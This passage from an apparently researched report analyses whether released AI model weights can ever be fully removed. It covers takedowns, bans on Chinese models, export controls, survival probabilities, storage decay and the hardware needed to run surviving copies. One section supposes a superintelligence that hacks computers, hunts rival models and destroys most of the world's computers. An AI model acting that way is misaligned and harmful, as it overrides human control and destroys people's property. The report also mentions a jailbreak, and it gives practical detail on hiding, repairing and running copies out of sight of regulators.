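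Civitai itself later had to remove models. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models for making images of real people and gave uploaders a short period before it deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had already started archiving models when Civitai hinted at changes, and that they sped up after the announcement. Hundreds of people joined a chat group to find the banned models, and some shared a program that moved them to Hugging Face in batches. More than 5,000 ended up there. The notice was fair to the uploaders, but it also gave the archivists time to organise.

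### The American debate over Chinese models

A government can forbid people to use a model even if its developer is abroad and wants them to have it. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Uko (2026) reported renewed US interest in a ban on security grounds in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The article noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

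Officials also discussed milder measures, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. These included cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models, and limits on government purchasing. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List. The article describes this as effectively blocking American access to their technology without a licence, although the list mainly restricts what others may supply to listed companies. None of these measures would erase a model that an American company had already downloaded.

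By November the administration was considering an even milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using those models, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and the government had so far taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

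The story's examples show why a ban would be awkward. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, but says it runs all its Chinese models through approved American providers. The service can continue without Alibaba supplying anything, so the government has no connection to China to cut. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The model now has an American name, and a rule about "Chinese models" would have to define how much further training makes a model American. Reuters had also found an Alibaba model on a US government website.

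A ban could still have a large effect on businesses. The government could order American cloud companies to stop offering Kimi or Qwen, and most large customers would presumably switch within weeks. The three most heavily used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, so the change would be noticeable. But hobbyists, criminals, foreign companies and anyone willing to break the law in a private data centre could keep running their copies.

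The disclosure plan would have less effect on use, but it could help anyone who later wanted to enforce a wider ban. Officials would get a list of companies that probably had copies or paid somebody who did. Currently they have to ask companies directly, as two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, did this year when they wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash about their use of Chinese AI. The list would not include private individuals, or companies that kept old weights in a backup but no longer used them.

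Some legal commentary favours controlling models before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues for mandatory safety testing of all models, wherever they come from. Testing an American developer's model before publication could prevent the first download, but a Chinese developer could publish a model at home without taking the American test, and Americans could then download it from a Chinese site.

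The US Constitution may also limit what Congress can forbid. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. If courts decided that weights were speech, a law against publishing them would be much harder to defend than a rule about which software federal agencies may buy. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could carry out a ban on open-weight models.

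### Export controls

Export controls limit what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. They depend on someone having exclusive control of the item, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

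The most obvious time to control a model is before publication, when a government can forbid the developer to release it. As long as nobody has leaked or stolen the weights, that order covers every copy. After publication, a government can still restrict the sale of chips for running or improving the model. It can also restrict newer models that are still secret, whose outputs people might use to train the older one. None of these controls stops someone abroad from keeping a file they already have.

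Controls on publication could still make those files less valuable over time. If developers could no longer release the weights of new models, surviving copies would fall further behind the best closed systems each year.

### How a closed model went dark in one evening

A closed model is much easier to withdraw. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Khawam explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time.

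Anthropic believed the order came from a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could do the same things. It still complied, and a product used by hundreds of millions of people became unavailable without the government having to find any files.

Restoring access was just as simple. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026), while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The group numbered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A letter dated 30 June then removed the licence requirement, according to *U.S. Lifts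 Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026), and both models were back for their usual users by 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to show the government its most advanced models before releasing them.

Nobody could have made these changes with an open-weight model. Moonshot cannot suspend Kimi K3 for Americans who run their own copies, or switch it back on for approved hospitals. It also cannot keep those users' data for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks, as Anthropic does with its customers' data, because it never sees what they do.

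Anthropic must have kept the models' weights during the shutdown, however, because it restored access two and a half weeks later. Under a permanent ban, a closed model that had been shut down could still be a starting point for a more powerful AI. But the government would know whom to ask for it, and would probably have a handful of sites to inspect instead of thousands of unknown disks.

### Reducing access while copies remain

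Deleting a model can be worthwhile even when anyone could find another copy with a little searching, because many people do not search. The IEEE Spectrum article called the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face "undoubtedly a success", although its writers knew the model was still on Civitai. David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who had reported the abuse images, told ABC News that withdrawing the affected models was the right next step.

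Their case is strongest for misuse that depends on how many people have a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the risk after the LLaMA leak as repeated rolls of the dice, since every model in wide circulation gives somebody another chance to find a dangerous use for it. A deletion that halves the number of users reduces those chances, but harm would fall by less than half, because the people most intent on misusing a model are the least likely to give up when a download page is gone. The reduction could still be worthwhile, particularly where much of the harm comes from people acting on impulse.

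The argument for deleting a released model is weaker when the worry is that someone will use it to build a more powerful AI. That takes expertise and a lot of computing power, and a group with both needs only one copy, which it can easily find as a torrent. Deletion might not stop any of these groups, even if it stopped 99% of ordinary users.

Removal could matter more over decades. Disks fail and people delete old files, but while a model is on a popular site, new downloads replace the lost copies every day. Suppose R1 has between 2,500 and 250,000 holders, as estimated earlier, every public source disappears, and half of the remaining holders lose or delete their copies every two years. After ten years, between about 80 and 8,000 holders would be left. The rate of loss is only an illustration, but a copy would be much harder to find than it is today, especially for someone who did not already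 know a holder.

A removal can also prompt people to preserve a model. Meta's notices prompted the Bitcoin plan, and Civitai's ban led hundreds of people to collect files that most of them might otherwise have ignored. Archivists like these would not lose their copies in two years, and one of them could put a model back into circulation at any time. A host that wanted old weights to disappear might do better to quietly stop offering them once most users had moved on than to announce a ban while people still cared.

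## Judging whether every copy is gone

Checking that every copy of a model is gone is much harder than checking that a single file has been deleted, because some copies may be on disks that aren't on any list. Searchers who find nothing can't tell from that result whether no copies are left or they missed some. A government enforcing a ban would have this problem, and so would a superintelligence trying to prevent rivals.

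### The chance that no copy survives

Suppose N copies of a model exist, and each has a probability p of surviving a campaign to destroy them. If the fate of one copy has no bearing on the fate of the others, the chance that none survives is the chance of destroying one copy, multiplied by itself N times:

(1 − p)^N

The expected number of survivors is N × p.

If a campaign has a 99.99% chance of destroying each of 100,000 copies, then p is 0.0001 and ten copies survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about one in 22,000. The campaign would almost certainly leave at least one copy, even though it would be very successful by most standards.

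For a 99% chance that no copy survives, the expected number of survivors must be about 0.01. With 100,000 copies, p must be about one in ten million, a thousand times lower than in the first example.

The number of copies makes a large difference. The earlier estimates were 3,700 to 740,000 copies for DeepSeek-R1 and at most 36 for the little-known K2-Horizon.

| Copies | Expected survivors at 99.99% success | Chance that none survives | Miss rate needed for a 99% chance of none |
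|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 3,700 | 0.37 | 69% | 1 in 370,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 10 million |
| 740,000 | 74 | practically zero | 1 in 74 million |

A government could plausibly eliminate every copy of an obscure model soon after its release. Eliminating every copy of a famous one would require a success rate far higher than any police force or inspectorate achieves.

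Even if a campaign achieved such a low miss rate, its organisers would struggle to prove it. They could hide decoy disks and count how many the searchers found. If the searchers found all n decoys, the organisers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about 3/n. Showing that it was below one in ten million would take 30 million decoys, 300 times the number of real copies. The organisers would also have to hide the decoys in the same sorts of places where owners hide real copies.

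### One overlooked group

The formula assumes that copies survive or disappear independently, which they don't. Backups in one data centre may all be lost together, and all the drives in a country that refuses inspections may survive.

Destroying every copy can be easier when the copies are stored together. If 100,000 copies each had a 99.99% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance that none survived would be about 0.005%. If they were all in one building, and the campaign had a 99.99% chance of destroying everything inside, the chance that none survived would be 99.99%.

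Some groups of copies are much harder to eliminate than others. Suppose 99,000 of the copies are on servers that searchers can list, and the other 1,000 are on private drives that have been offline for years. If the searchers destroy every copy on the servers and 99% of those on the drives, ten survive on average, the same number as in the first example.

Searchers may also not know that a group exists. If there is a 10% chance that they have missed a club of archivists or a forgotten storeroom, the chance of complete removal can't be much above 90%, however thorough the work elsewhere. Offline drives are especially easy to miss, since even their owners may have forgotten what is on them.

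### Recognising a copy by its fingerprint

To identify model weights on a disk, searchers commonly calculate a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file and compare it with the hashes of known weights files. A match all but proves that the file is a copy, because two different files practically never have the same hash.

Searchers can't use the original file's hash to find altered copies, because any change to a file changes its hash. A version that has been fine-tuned, quantised or just converted to another file format won't match. Searchers could add the hashes of published versions to their list, but anyone can make a new version at home.

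A program could compare the weights on a disk directly with the original model's. A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's, and a quantised model's are roughly the original's after rounding, so the resemblance would usually be obvious. This takes more work per disk, and the program has to be able to read the file, which rules out encrypted copies because they look like random data.

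Better ways to recognize copies would help only with disks that searchers already have. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review by the US standards agency NIST, describes methods for examining drives as reliable when examiners use them appropriately, and notes that an examination creates no information that wasn't already on the drive. Examining 99,000 drives may turn up messages or records that mention other drives, but it can't show that no others exist.

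### How long stored copies last

A campaign could leave part of the job to time, because every storage medium eventually fails.

The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes some of the best figures on hard drive failures. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports an annualised failure rate of 1.73% among 354,415 of its drives between April and June 2026. That was high for the company, which had recorded 1.36% for all of 2025. The worst model, a 10-terabyte Seagate drive with an average age of about eight and a half years, failed at 9.33%. Age doesn't fully explain that rate, since an 8-terabyte Seagate model that was a year older on average failed at 2.46%.

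These drives run constantly in data centres, and Backblaze (2026) stresses that its failure rates depend on people actively managing the risk. When it found a fault that affected some drives as they switched off and on, it restarted those drives less often. A drive in a drawer wears less, but nobody monitors it, and it will eventually have to restart after years of standing still.

Some evidence on drives kept on shelves comes from Iron Mountain, a company that stores archives for the music industry. Mix's *The Digital Information Myth* reports that the company found 20% of the hard drives in an inventory unreadable. TechSpot adds that the drives were from the 1990s and that some had failed despite good storage. If they were about 25 years old, an average of a little under 1% failed each year. People had paid to store these drives, so drives left in attics may have done worse.

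Flash memory, used in solid-state drives and USB sticks, is less reliable when left without power because it holds data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, requires consumer drives to keep data for one year without power at 30°C, and data-centre drives for three months at 40°C, according to VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power*. IBM warns customers about leaving systems off for longer in *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown*.

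Those limits understate how long flash would keep a stored model. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that a drive must meet them after its owner has written as much data as its rating allows. Someone who saves a model once and puts the drive away has hardly worn it. A manufacturer's datasheet, *Data Retention*, lists typical retention of up to five years for a new drive. Owners can also restart the retention period by rewriting the data, according to Solidigm's *App note SSD Data retention*.

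Tape lasts longer. CLIR's *Life Expectancy*, a 1990s guide for libraries, put the upper limit at about thirty years. Fujifilm, which sells tape, cites later research suggesting that audio tape could stay playable for up to 100 years at room temperature. Audio tape can lose a little of its signal and still play, so the figure for data may be lower.

Discs vary widely in how long they last. The Canadian Conservation Institute gives recordable Blu-ray discs an average of five to ten years, according to TechRadar's *Blu-ray is dying so I believe it's now time for 'obsolete' tape*. DeepSeek-R1 would fill 28 of the 25-gigabyte discs, and a complete copy needs all of them. If each disc had a 90% chance of still being readable, the chance that all 28 were would be about 5%. The maker of M-Disc, an archival disc, says it can preserve files for 1,000 years or more. Arcserve's *Data Storage Lifespans*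 repeats this claim, but the discs haven't existed long enough for anyone to confirm it.

Careful owners don't depend on any single disk or tape lasting. *Offline Archive Media Trade Study* (Bodoh, 2025) describes an archive at the US Geological Survey that has used 15 kinds of tape since 1978, moving its data to newer tapes before the old ones deteriorate. The archive must have a working copy and a master copy, ideally on different media, and prefers to have another at a separate site. A private collector could do much the same cheaply. TechRadar prices an 18-terabyte tape cartridge at $88. It would hold about 25 models the size of R1, although the drive that reads it costs extra.

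Suppose that 100,000 copies exist, 5% of those left fail each year and nobody makes new ones. About 7,700 would be left after 50 years (100,000 × 0.95^50). The total halves every 13 or 14 years, and the expected number takes about 225 years to fall below one. At Backblaze's average drive failure rate of 1.73%, about 42,000 copies would be left after 50 years, compared with about 750 at the 9.33% rate of its worst drive model.

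People delete files faster than drives fail, but some keep files more carefully than others, so an average rate of loss can be very misleading over long periods. If the number of copies halved every two years, the rate used earlier as an illustration, practically none of 100,000 copies would be left after 50 years. But if 1,000 of those copies belonged to archivists who lost only 5% a year, and the other 99,000 still halved every two years, about 77 would be left, practically all of them the archivists'.

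### What a few wrong bits do to a model

An old drive may still produce an almost intact file. JEDEC's limit for consumer drives is one unrecoverable error in 10^15 bits. R1's files contain about 5.6 × 10^12 bits, so a healthy drive would hit an error in fewer than one full read in 100. A drive that has spent decades in an attic could make far more errors.

How much an error matters depends on which bit is wrong. Many weights files store each number in 16 bits, in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, a fraction and an exponent. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effects for bfloat16, a common format of this kind. A wrong sign bit reverses the number's sign. A wrong fraction bit changes the number by at most half its value. But a wrong bit at the top of the exponent can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, which is so large that it can ruin every later calculation.

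In one set of tests, Llama 3.1 8B began to lose accuracy when one bit in 10 billion was wrong. At one in a billion, it did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test. A stored file could probably tolerate more errors than this, because the researchers also corrupted the intermediate results that a model calculates as it runs. In a smaller Llama model they tested, these results outnumbered the weights by about 156 to one.

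Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, ran a test that more closely resembles file damage. They flipped one random bit at a time in the weights of three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. On the programming test where this did the most harm, average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%. On multiple-choice tests, it fell by less than two percentage points. A model with one wrong bit is therefore usually still usable, though some single-bit errors can break it.

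Quantised copies may tolerate bit errors better, because a weight stored as an 8-bit whole number has no exponent to corrupt. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small 8-bit model 500 times with three wrong bits in every 10,000. The model performed near normally in most trials and failed badly in 26.

Owners can also prepare for damage. *SANAI* (2026) describes a way to build error correction into the weights without using extra memory. With this protection, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 83.8% on a multiple-choice test at an error rate of 6%, while unprotected models did no better than guessing at an error rate of 1%. Most copies now on people's disks presumably lack this protection.

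People can repair an unprotected file using a second damaged copy. A torrent's hashes show which pieces are bad, and the second copy can supply them unless it has errors in the same places. Two drives that searchers had written off could therefore produce one perfect copy. Someone with only one damaged file could look for abnormally large weights and replace them with ordinary values. Ko and colleagues use a similar idea to protect models in a computer's memory, but their method relies on check data stored in advance.

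### The smallpox vials of 2014

Health authorities have had to judge whether every copy of a virus was gone. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it recommended keeping the virus at only two centres, one American and one Russian.

On 1 July 2014, a scientist packing up a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found 327 old vials in 12 cardboard boxes in a shared cold room. Six of the vials were labeled as variola, the smallpox virus, according to the agency's review (FDA, 2016). Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* says that later tests confirmed the labels were correct.

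The vials dated from about 1946 to 1964, but the building went up in 1968, so someone must have carried them in, and the FDA could not find out who. The scientist had used the room since 1992 and recalled that it was not empty then. The agency did not make a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003, when a federal programme for controlling dangerous agents began.

The smallpox virus sat on a shelf in a government building for 34 years after the disease was eradicated, apparently without anyone trying to hide it. The FDA did not plan a search of all its shared cold stores until the virus turned up during a move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). Few organisations had ever worked with smallpox, and those that had were used to keeping records, whereas thousands of people have downloaded R1 and most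 of them kept no record of it.

The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make a model harder to remove than the vials. The FDA handed the vials to a secure laboratory on the day of the discovery, and in February 2015 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention destroyed all six while WHO officials watched. Someone who finds an old model on a disk can copy it within hours and send it to thousands of people, and destroying the disk afterwards doesn't remove those copies. A weights file can also be harder to recognize than the vials, which had typed labels, because it can have any name.

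Smallpox is worse in one respect, because the virus spreads by itself once it infects someone, while weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them. Smallpox also makes people visibly ill, so doctors could confirm that it had stopped circulating without knowing about the vials. Officials could similarly look for large computers running a banned model, but they would not find copies that nobody is running.

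### A superintelligent searcher

A superintelligence would be much better than human inspectors at finding any copy that had left a trace. It could presumably break into most connected computers and recognise altered models by comparing their weights or behaviour. It could also combine download logs, purchase records and old messages to work out who probably had a copy. Nobody has evidence of how well this would work, but the formula shows roughly how well it would need to work.

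Suppose the searcher destroys every connected copy and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each of the 1,000 offline drives, independently of the others. On average, one copy would survive, and the chance that none survives is about 37%. To have a 99% chance that none survives, the searcher's chance of missing each drive could be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

A more intelligent searcher can draw better conclusions from evidence, but some drives have left hardly any. If someone copied a model onto a friend's disk in 2025 and neither ever mentioned it, there may be no evidence to reason from. The searcher would then have to look inside buildings, which requires robots or cooperative people. It could destroy every drive it found without checking for copies, but it would still have to find the drives.

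A superintelligence could also destroy every computer capable of running a large model, and then it would not need to destroy the disks that hold the files. A NIST report on archival discs notes that long-lasting media do not guarantee that anyone can retrieve the data decades later, because this also requires working hardware and software. Big data centres and the factories that make their chips are conspicuous. MIRI's proposed "off switch" relies on this by concentrating on hardware and monitored sites.

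Because small models run on laptops, the searcher could make every surviving copy unusable only by destroying most of the world's computers and preventing people from building more. That would be vastly more destructive than deleting files, but the searcher would need to know much less about where the files were. If it were worried only about the largest models, it could destroy far fewer machines.

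Destroying the computers would also make the remaining copies disappear sooner, because people could no longer move old files to new drives. Suppose a search has reduced 100,000 copies to an expected ten, and 5% of the remainder fail each year. The chance that none is left reaches 99% after about 135 years, or after about 20 years if half fail every two years. A few archival discs might last longer than either period, but their owners would still need a machine that could read them.

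## Checking what a surviving copy needs before it can run

To run a model from a disk with readable weights, someone also needs a few small files that go with the weights, software that can use them, a computer with enough memory, electricity, and the skill to put all this together. Most of these would still be easy to get under a ban, at least for a small model, but any of them could be missing after a collapse.

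### The files and the software

Developers usually split a large model into many files. DeepSeek-R1's weights come in 163 files, each containing parts of the model that the others lack, so a copy missing even one won't work.

The copy also needs some small files to run. A settings file specifies how many layers the model has and how they fit together. The tokenizer matches each token to a number, and without it the model's output is a list of numbers that nobody can read. Someone who has lost the tokenizer may be able to use one from a related model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has the same tokenizer as the much smaller and more common 8-billion-parameter version.

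The GGUF format keeps a model's weights, tokenizer and settings together, so a piece is less likely to be lost. By July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face had GGUF versions of even Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters.

The software is easier to overlook. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for K3's successor, gives instructions for running the model with either of two free programs, Transformers and vLLM. The first step for vLLM is to download the program, and the Transformers instructions work only if that program is already installed. Without the internet, someone who had saved only the weights could follow neither set of instructions. A useful archive therefore includes the program that runs the model, everything that program depends on and the drivers for the graphics card, in versions that work together.

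A new model may also run well on only some hardware. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) says customers want open weights partly so they can run a model on their own machines. But TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it a little unclear how easy this would be at first, because Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips. If development stopped soon after such a release, the survivors might have to finish adapting the software to other hardware themselves.

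### How much memory a model takes

The size of a model's file depends on the number of weights and the number of bits that store each one:

file size in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Ergo takes up about 550 gigabytes at 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

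Real 4-bit files are slightly larger than the formula gives. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantisation software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a number for each block, called a scale, that sets its range of values. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 27-billion-weight model to 15.2 gigabytes. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives 15 gigabytes for Qwen3.6 27B, a model of this size.

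For the model to run at a reasonable speed, the whole file has to fit in the computer's memory. This is true even of a mixture-of-experts model, because each token may need different weights from the last. The computer also needs memory for the intermediate results that the software stores for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, these can take up many gigabytes.

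### How fast it can run

To produce one token, the computer has to fetch every active weight from memory. When it is working on a single text, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the memory's bandwidth (the amount of data it can deliver per second) sets a limit on speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Ergo uses about 55 billion parameters for each token, which is 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A computer with a memory bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second could produce at most about 14 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Apple's best laptop chip already had that bandwidth in 2023, but no laptop has enough memory to hold Ergo.

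Measured speeds fall below the formula's limit, and the gap is larger when a model uses few parameters per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and no experts reads about 40 gigabytes per token at 4 bits. On a laptop with a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second, the limit is just under 14 tokens per second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports actual speeds of 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, so its limit on the same machine is about 200, but its measured speed was only 40 to 60. With so little data to read, other work takes up most of the time. Speed also depends on the program running the model, and Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* concludes that having enough memory can't make up for severe software bottlenecks.

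A computer with too little memory to hold a model can still run it by reading the weights from disk, but far more slowly. A fast solid-state drive delivers perhaps 7 gigabytes per second, so Ergo would take about four seconds per token, or half an hour for a 500-token answer. An ordinary hard drive, at about 0.2 gigabytes per second, would take 19 hours for the same answer. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would help somewhat. These speeds are too slow for conversation, but after a collapse a group with one important question might be willing to wait.

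These limits apply to one text at a time. A server that works on many texts at once can use each weight it fetches for all of them, so its total output can be many times higher. This matters more for research than for conversation, because research might require thousands of attempts at a problem.

### A laptop, a graphics card and a server

The table applies both formulas to three machines. The laptop is Apple's MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and the most memory available. The graphics card is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which is made for gaming, and the server has eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

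| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Open-weight model | File size | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 128 GB | 614 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.8 GB | at least 47 |
| One graphics card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB | Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 GB | 133 |
| One server | 640 GB | 26,800 GB | Ergo | 550 GB | 975 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would need 142 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, too much for the laptop. A volunteer made it fit by storing most of the weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8. The table's figure of 47 assumes 8 bits for all 13 billion active parameters, so the true limit is higher. The server's limit is very optimistic because its eight chips have to keep exchanging results.

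In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest score of any model that fitted on the laptop, with 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with a file less than a fifth of the size. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on the laptop or on a single graphics card.

Qwen3.8-27B also has a new competitor, Inkling 2 Mini, which uses only about 3 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling writes about 200 tokens per second on two older gaming cards and beats Qwen on most published coding benchmarks. However, it did worse than Qwen in the first independent test on real coding work because it read the code but didn't edit any files. Until there are more tests like this, Qwen is probably the better choice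 for someone who wants to keep a model for years.

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, doesn't fit on the server in the table. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models in early December, and Ergo was about six months behind. At 1.4 terabytes, Kimi would fit on a newer server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together have over 2 terabytes of memory.

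People without such a server could connect several smaller machines. 华尔街见闻 reports that developers can now run large mixture-of-experts models across multiple consumer devices. Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits would need about a dozen of the expensive 128-gigabyte laptops, which are much easier to hide than a data centre. If each laptop held some of the layers and they worked in turn, the group would be no faster than one laptop with enough memory. Kimi has about 104 billion active parameters, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the group could generate at most about 12 tokens per second, and passing results between machines would slow it further.

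Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the models people can run on each kind of hardware, using scores from around 1 September 2026. On the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the leading closed model. The gap was ten points for the best open-weight model that fitted on one server, and 23 points for the best that fitted on one graphics card.

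A gap of 23 points is large. On an earlier version of the index, Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, scored 23 points below gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, but someone with a single card is clearly working with a much weaker model than you would expect from the headline gap of three points.

### How soon home computers catch up

Small models have improved so quickly that home computers can run models as capable as older frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* included no newer version of this estimate as of October 2026.

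One comparison in Epoch's data uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In July 2025, the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74%. OpenAI's o1, which needed a data centre, had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer than these roughly seven months because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

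Ahmad Osman expects a longer delay for the largest open-weight models. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he predicted that in roughly 18 months, by late 2027, a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Osman called the forecast conservative, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's figures.

The hardware has changed much less than the models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* shows that from May 2024 to May 2026, the maximum memory in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes, while the score of the best model that fit rose from 10 to 47. Bandwidth grew by about half. A laptop from late 2023 can therefore run a model from 2026, though more slowly than a new laptop can, so survivors would not need the latest machines to use the latest small models.

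This progress depends on developers continuing to train small models. If all development stopped today, someone with one graphics card would still have only today's best small model a year later, and would have to improve it themselves to get the equivalent of today's best model.

### What quantisation costs

The hardware figures above mostly assume 4 bits per weight, which makes a model somewhat worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a model without experts typically loses 1 to 3 points on the Intelligence Index at 4 bits. Qwen3.6 27B would score 43 to 45 instead of 46. That is still at least ten points above gpt-oss-120B, a model from the previous summer with over four times as many parameters, so the loss is small compared with a year's progress.

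The same estimate makes the choice of model for the laptop less clear. DeepSeek V4 Flash led Qwen3.6 27B by one point when both ran at full precision. DeepSeek's 2-bit version loses slightly more than a typical 4-bit model, so Qwen may well be better on a laptop.

More severe compression is riskier. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested Bonsai 2, a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which each weight can have only three values. The file is 7.2 gigabytes. The model ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, but it got 12 of 47 cases right on a test of routing requests, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. That is too few cases to measure the loss precisely, but all of the loss came from one field of the answer, which the model got wrong in the same way every time. TerminalBytes (2026), in *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally*, tried a 1-bit version and described the result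 as "brain damage".

Average scores can also hide problems that appear in long tasks. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using Qwen models in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still would not trust the model to work unsupervised, because it sometimes made things up or repeated itself endlessly. Both problems were most noticeable in versions compressed to fit a consumer card. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that compressed models should not be judged only by short questions, since one endless loop can ruin a task with hundreds of steps.

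People with enough storage should therefore keep the original weights as well as a compressed version. They can compress the original again at any time, using a better method if someone has invented one, but they can't recover the original weights from the compressed version.

### Electricity, skill and models kept for emergencies

A small model needs little power. TerminalBytes ran Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer, and measured 64 watts for the graphics processor and 6 watts for the main processor. One large solar panel could supply that in good sunshine. An RTX 5090 graphics card can draw 575 watts, in addition to the power used by the rest of the computer. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, plus the power for cooling. After a collapse, a household could probably power the Mac, but the server would need a generator or a working grid.

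Setting up a large model also takes skill. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 23% said that deploying, hosting or scaling open models was challenging because of its complexity, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge. Survivors might not have the internet or other people to ask for help, as these developers did. But they could start with a small model that runs on a laptop and ask it how to set up a larger one. It would make mistakes, but error messages would reveal many of them.

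Some people already keep models for emergencies. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that he had put several on a USB stick in case civilisation collapsed. He compared them to a condensed and faulty Wikipedia that could help restart society. Project N.O.M.A.D., a free software package for an offline emergency computer, combines a local chatbot with maps and a copy of Wikipedia. This is sensible because people can check the chatbot's answers against the encyclopaedia.

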